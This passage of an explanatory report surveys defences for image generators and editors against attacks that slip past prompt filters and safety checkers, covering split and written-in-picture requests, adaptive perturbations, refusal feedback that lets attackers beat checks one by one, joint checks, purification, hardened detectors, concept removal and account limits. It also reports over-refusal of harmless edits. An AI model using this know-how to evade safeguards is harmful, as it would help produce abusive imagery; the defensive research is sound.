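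The gains were smaller against an attacker who knew the whole system. The group's error rate was 10% to 20% lower than an unprotected classifier's, except against the weakest version of the attack, where the group gave no benefit. Preparing each picture took about five times as long. Even these gains may be overstated, because Meng and colleagues used a fast attack that changes the picture in a single step. In an earlier paper, He and colleagues warned that this attack can fail where slower, repeated searches succeed.

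Other tests support that warning. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested groups of classifiers that alter their input pictures, and found that the groups did not provide the expected protection against adaptive attacks. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that earlier papers in favour of varied groups had tested them only with existing attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found the same problem in a more recent defence that combined many predictions. On one collection of photographs, a standard set of attacks succeeded at most 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85%.

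Most of these systems combine classifiers by voting or averaging, whereas any one filter in a stack can block a prompt or image. A stack should be harder to beat, because an attacker has to get past every filter instead of a majority. The three-detector test by He et al. is the closest to a stack, and combining the detectors still added little protection.

### What a refusal reveals

Attackers who can't see inside a stack learn much more from its responses if they can tell which check refused. Suppose an attacker can change the wording and the picture independently. Each new wording has a 1% chance of passing the prompt filter, and each new picture has a 1% chance of passing the safety checker.

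If every failure looks the same, the attacker has to get both the wording and the picture past the filters in the same try, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 tries on average. If the service shows which check refused, the attacker can first find a wording that passes, keep it, and then work on the picture. Each stage takes about 100 tries, so the whole search takes about 200, even though the filters' miss rates are the same in both cases.

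Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example with passwords. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each of several servers, each extra server adds about the same amount of work, but if all the servers share a hidden flaw, the extra servers add almost none. A stack of checks is more like the first case when the attacker can tell which check refused, and more like the second when both checks share a blind spot.

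Feedback saves less work when the filters are weak. With the miss rates from the main example, it would cut the average number of tries from about 13 to about 7. The saving is also smaller if the attacker can't change one part of the attack without affecting the other. In ordinary text-to-image generation, a new wording usually produces a different picture, so a change that helps with the safety checker can make the prompt filter refuse again.

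*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* found that the form of a refusal can reveal which layer produced it. Combining several layers still lowered the attack's success rate.

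## What protects better than two checks that work separately?

A third check adds little if it misses the same requests as the first two. Operators can instead give a check more of the request to examine, make it harder to mislead, or make the generator less able to produce harmful images. Researchers tested all three approaches in 2025 and 2026, and many of the defences blocked most known attacks. Fewer tests measured how many harmless requests a defence blocked, and fewer still included an attacker who adapted to the defence.

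### Judging the whole edit

Split and visual attacks exploit checks that examine each input separately. The obvious remedy is to work out the complete edit and then judge it.

Ye and colleagues tested four ways of doing this with Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model that accepts every request when it runs without safeguards. One check extracts any words from the pictures and passes them and the typed instruction to a text classifier. In a second, a small vision-language model describes the requested edit, and the classifier judges the description.

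The other two checks use introspection, a method that Hou and colleagues introduced. Qwen-Image-Edit already contains a vision-language model that interprets requests. Before any drawing starts, an added instruction makes this model judge whether the edited picture would be safe. In Ye and colleagues' version, called decomposed introspection, the model must first state what the user wants to change, what should happen to it and what the result should be.

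The researchers presented the same 766 harmful edits in two ways, as instructions written inside a picture and as split requests with no words in the picture. The delays are for the split requests.

| Check | Written instructions rejected | Split requests rejected | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 78.2% | 4.1% | 1.83 s |
| Description by a small model | 70.0% | 65.0% | 1.24 s |
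| Introspection | 76.1% | 68.4% | 5.70 s |
| Decomposed introspection | 96.0% | 93.1% | 4.37 s |

Text extraction failed on the split requests because their pictures contained no words. An operator who tested only written instructions would have ranked text extraction second of the four.

With decomposed introspection, Qwen-Image-Edit accepted 6.92% of split requests, down from 100%, and 2.35% led to valid, high-risk edits, down from 54.31%. But the check was weakest in categories where a single failure can do great damage. Calculating from the published percentages gives 22 accepted requests out of 122 (18%) in the categories for child abuse, non-consensual intimate pictures and hate, compared with 31 of the other 644 (5%).

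Introspection was much less effective in Hou and colleagues' own test, where it lowered acceptance of visual instructions from 100% to 66.9%. Acceptance ranged from 8.1% to 100% across categories. Comparing the 66.9% with 6.92% exaggerates the newer method's advantage, because the two tests used different requests and model versions. On Ye and colleagues' 766 split requests, the older method accepted 31.6%.

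### How many harmless edits does a joint check block?

Ye and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless requests using the same source pictures and split format. They tried both introspection methods with the original, strict rules and with relaxed ones.

| Check | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection, strict | 68.4% | 44% |
| Introspection, relaxed | 48.7% | 55% |
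| Decomposed introspection, strict | 93.1% | 11% |
| Decomposed introspection, relaxed | 66.8% | 60% |

Under the strict rule for decomposed introspection, the model had to reject any edit that wasn't definitely safe, and could not assume that the user had permission or a good purpose. Requests rarely include proof of either, so even an ordinary change to a document could be rejected. Under the relaxed rule, missing permission alone was not a reason to refuse.

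If an operator used the relaxed rule and then refused a random 82% of the requests that passed, the service would accept 11% of the harmless requests, the same as under the strict rule, and reject about 94% of the harmful ones. The strict rule did no better, rejecting 93.1% of harmful requests, mostly because it refused almost everything.

The relaxed version of decomposed introspection rejected 66.8% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. Without decomposition, relaxed introspection barely distinguished the two, rejecting 48.7% and 45%. Wrongly refusing 40% of ordinary edits would make a service nearly unusable, but these harmless requests resembled attacks more than most people's requests do. An operator could reduce wrongful refusals by running the check only on requests that include a second picture or visible instructions. A more capable vision-language model might also judge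 better than the one built into this editor.

A good joint check could also prevent some wrong refusals. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang and colleagues asked Google's and OpenAI's services to obscure or anonymise sensitive details in unsafe pictures. Each refused about 20% of these requests, although the edits would have made the pictures less harmful. OpenAI's model also refused every request with one harmful instruction but accepted 33% of requests with another that a moderation tool had scored as equally risky. The researchers suspect that particular words triggered the refusals.

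Ye and colleagues did not adapt the attacks in these tests to the new checks, and some evidence suggests that an attacker who did so would succeed more often. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta model that judges text and pictures together. Small perturbations raised the share of harmful content that it misclassified from 21% to 70%. A joint check removes the gap between two separate checks, but an attacker can still mislead the model.

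### Cleaning uploaded pictures

If an attack depends on a perturbation, the operator can try to remove that perturbation before the picture reaches the generator, which researchers call purification. Simple methods blur or compress the picture. A diffusion purifier adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

Purification can't stop a split request or a written instruction, because both are visible to people and remain in the cleaned picture. It also makes photo editing worse, because it can remove details that users expect to keep in the parts they didn't change.

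Most of the available tests use image classifiers instead of generators, and their results are discouraging. *TARO* (2026) tested purifiers against DiffBreak, an adaptive attack whose broad, smooth changes are hard for a denoiser to remove. The classifier identified none of the attacked pictures correctly with either of two standard diffusion purifiers. Two newer purifiers, including TARO, did substantially better. The test covered only 64 small pictures, repeated three times, and DiffBreak's designers had studied the older purifiers.

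Keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between purifiers at random, may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, an attack prepared on one diffusion purifier caused errors an average of 80.4% of the time with other purifiers, including some that blur or compress. The attack changed no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. However, all the purifiers fed the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it, so attacking a service with a private model would be harder.

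Purification can at least slow an attacker. A diffusion purifier gives a slightly different result each time, so the perturbation has to work across many possible results. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a fairly weak diffusion purifier processed only 16 pictures a day on each high-end graphics processor. At that rate, an attacker could still get a single picture but would struggle to get thousands.

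Researchers have also built diffusion purifiers for text. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reports that no published adaptive attack had broken the two main ones by June 2026. It describes such an attack as straightforward but unaddressed, so the purifiers may not have been seriously tested.

### Repeating the check with small changes

Many attacks are fragile. A perturbation that gets one picture past the checker may fail when the generator starts from slightly different noise. *SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses this weakness to defend against such attacks. It generates 16 pictures from slightly different versions of the same request, runs the safety checker on each, and blocks the request if the checker flags more than a set share of them.

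The researchers tested SC-Pro on MMA-Diffusion's 61 altered pictures and on 61 harmless edits. The table shows how many got through a single check and how many got through the version of SC-Pro that worked best for each checker.

| Safety checker | Attacks passed: single check | Attacks passed: SC-Pro | Harmless passed: single check | Harmless passed: SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in checker | 79.24% | 8.20% | 97.81% | 86.89% |
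| MHSC | 26.23% | 8.20% | 98.36% | 98.36% |
| Q16 | 68.85% | 45.90% | 99.45% | 91.80% |

These figures are bypass rates, not success rates. With MHSC, the number of attacks that got through fell from 16 to 5, without the system blocking more harmless edits. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers seem to have chosen the settings using the same samples.

Park and colleagues also tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, who prepared each attack to work across many small variations. SneakyPrompt's bypass rate rose from about 18% to as much as 59.80%, so the defence lost much of its benefit against text attacks. Adapted attacks that used altered pictures had a bypass rate of at most 13.11%.

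But the low rate for pictures is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Even against a single check, the adapted pictures got through only 6.56% or 40.98% of the time, depending on how the researchers prepared them, compared with 80.33% for the original attack. The adapted attacks were poor to begin with, and a better-designed one might succeed more often.

SC-Pro is also slow because it generates every picture 16 times. It took about 65 seconds per request on an older data-centre processor. A version that used a faster, simplified generator for the extra pictures took about 2.5 seconds, but it let through 32.50% of SneakyPrompt's requests instead of 18.67%. The faster version worked only for generating pictures from text, because no such generator was available for editing.

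### Training checkers on altered pictures

A CLIP-based checker is easy to mislead because a tiny change in the pixels can move a picture's embedding a long way. Developers can train the picture encoder to resist such changes. One method, called FARE, adjusts the encoder φ to make this quantity as small as possible across the training pictures:

max over |δ| ≤ ε of |φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)|²

For each picture x, the training program searches for the change δ, within the limit ε, that moves the embedding furthest. It then adjusts the encoder so that the altered picture's embedding stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered picture. The embeddings of ordinary pictures hardly change, so a developer can replace the old encoder in an existing system with the hardened one.

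Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested the method on detectors of explicit pictures. They compared the hardened encoder with an ordinary one and with the detector used to screen the LAION-5B dataset. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The last column gives false alarms on unaltered pictures.

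| Detector | Explicit pictures caught: unaltered | Explicit pictures caught: altered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Hardened CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| LAION detector and hardened CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% |

On unaltered pictures, the first three detectors caught explicit content almost equally well, so the LAION detector would have looked best in an ordinary test because of its low false alarm rate. How much the hardening helped became clear only under attack.

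The attacker in this test knew the encoder but not the classifier or the reference pictures that turned the encoder's embeddings into a decision. When the attacker also knew the LAION detector's classifier, that detector caught nothing, so the hardened encoder's 82.8% may not hold against an attacker with full access.

An attacker can also alter harmless pictures to make them look explicit to a detector, for example to get another person's pictures blocked. The hardened detector correctly classified 56.4% of such pictures, but the combined detector only 9.3%.

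The test applies most directly to a check on uploads, because the attacker altered the same pictures that the detector examined. A safety checker examines the generator's output, which users can influence only indirectly, so a hardened safety checker would probably be more difficult to defeat.

### Choosing checkers that differ

The combined detector caught more altered pictures than either of its parts, and this wasn't just because it flagged more pictures overall. If the hardened detector had reached the same 10.4% false alarm rate through random refusals, it would have caught only about 83% of the altered explicit pictures, not 91.0%. (The pair can't have been a simple stack, whose false alarm rate could not exceed 1.8% + 7.8% = 9.6%.)

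The combination may work well because only one part is hardened, so attacks transfer less easily between the two. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends that developers make it a separate security goal for defences to have different weaknesses, as well as making each defence stronger.

Different training data can also help. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt filter trained on about 250,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. The sources included film guides for parents, which describe violent scenes as well as nudity. Such a filter would complement Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, which covers only sexual content. The researchers report that their filter caught 14% more harmful prompts than competing filters, with 8% higher precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). But it examines only text, so it can't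 help when the harm comes from an uploaded picture.

Checks can also differ in when they run. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) describes a detector that runs while the diffusion model is generating the image. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the detector remained accurate on several kinds of adversarial prompt. An attacker who has prepared for a prompt filter and a safety checker might not have prepared for a check that runs between them.

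Varied checks help less against attackers who can search for a way past all of them at once, as He and colleagues did with three detectors. An operator therefore also needs to limit how easily outsiders can test attacks on the checks.

### Changing what the generator can draw

Concept removal, also called erasure or unlearning, changes a generator's weights so that it can't easily produce a particular kind of content. It can still prevent harm when every check has missed a request. In Yan and colleagues' test, retraining a model to remove sexual content greatly weakened the MMA-Diffusion attack.

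Newer methods seem to resist attacks better than early ones. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compared several of these methods on MMA-Diffusion's prompts and two other sets. Three recent methods produced nudity notably less often than two older ones, ESD and UCE. The most resistant, ConceptPrune, switches off the units in the network that respond to the unwanted content.

Defenses can rank differently depending on the attack. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded less often against its method than against the others compared. The method came second against an attack that searches for an embedding instead of a prompt.

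Removal can also affect content the developer wanted to keep. *Concept Acupuncturist*'s method sometimes removed the whole person from the picture on sexual test prompts, although people still appeared normally when the prompt was harmless.

The model may also still contain the unwanted content. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers gave altered models part of a picture to complete, and many of the models still showed traces of the removed concept. This is especially concerning for inpainting, where every request includes part of a picture. According to *VisualErase* (2026), other researchers have recovered removed concepts without using text.

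Sometimes removed content can return without an attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that a prompt that seems safe in one test can produce the removed content when the generator starts from different random noise. A developer who generates only one picture per prompt could miss this, and users of a real service could then get the content by running the same prompt again.

Many of the strongest attacks on concept removal require the model's weights, or at least the ability to supply an embedding directly. Customers of a hosted service usually have neither, so concept removal may protect such a service better than those attacks suggest, especially when combined with other checks. It can't prevent harms that come from combining harmless things, such as a false safety sign beside a frozen lake, because the developer would have to remove the concept of signs or lakes from the model.

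### Limiting what an account can try

An operator can also make successful attacks harder to find. Repeated tries accounted for most of the success of Mirage's picture attack. Without repeats, the attack succeeded against Stable Diffusion's checker 7.5% of the time. If each try had that chance independently, suspending accounts after three refusals would hold the success rate to about 21% per account.

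Suspensions also affect innocent users, so they are fair only if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose someone makes 20 harmless requests to a service that refuses 17.4% of harmless requests, as the example stack of GPT-4o-mini and the Multihead Detector does. If the errors are independent, that person has about a 70% chance of being refused at least three times. With a 1% false alarm rate, the chance would be about 0.1%. A service with error-prone filters should therefore have a person review an account before suspending it, or count only refusals for the most serious content.

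These calculations assume each attacker has only one account. Someone who can open new accounts freely gets a new set of tries with each one, so the limit works better if accounts are hard to replace or if the operator can link accounts belonging to the same person.

Refusals should also not reveal which check acted, because attackers could use that information to defeat the checks one at a time. Even if every refusal used the same message, its timing would identify the check, because a prompt filter can respond in milliseconds but a safety checker can act only after the generator has made a picture. The service can hide this difference by sending every refusal about the same time after the request. However, people whose harmless requests are refused won't know whether to change their wording or their picture. The operator can still record internally which check acted, and needs to do so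 anyway to measure each check's errors.

Account reviews can reveal patterns that no check on a single request would find. A reviewer who examines a whole conversation can recognise a forbidden picture that the user is building in harmless steps. Dozens of rewordings of a refused request are much stronger evidence of bad intent than any one of them. But these reviews require the operator to keep users' prompts and pictures and let staff look at them, which creates privacy risks.

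### When users run the model themselves

All of these measures require the operator to control the software. Someone who downloads an open model can delete the filter, the purifier or the introspection instruction, and has no account that the operator could suspend.

In Yang and colleagues' tests of Qwen-Image-Edit, the protection in Alibaba's hosted version was weak, and all of it came from software around the model. The hosted version blocked 7.2% of requests with harmful instructions and 12.0% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. The open model it is based on accepted all 5,940 requests when the researchers ran it on their own computers.

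Switching off the checks can be a routine step in research. For *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025), researchers used SDXL Lightning, an open generator, to make explicit pictures for training a classifier that examines prompts and pictures together. They first disabled the generator's prompt filter and its check on finished pictures.

Concept removal is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights, leaving no separate program to switch off. But a user with the weights can run attacks that a hosted service's customers can't, or retrain the model on the removed content. If the developer has already released an earlier version, users can keep using that. Removal is therefore most useful before a model's first release, and even then it only makes the content harder to produce.
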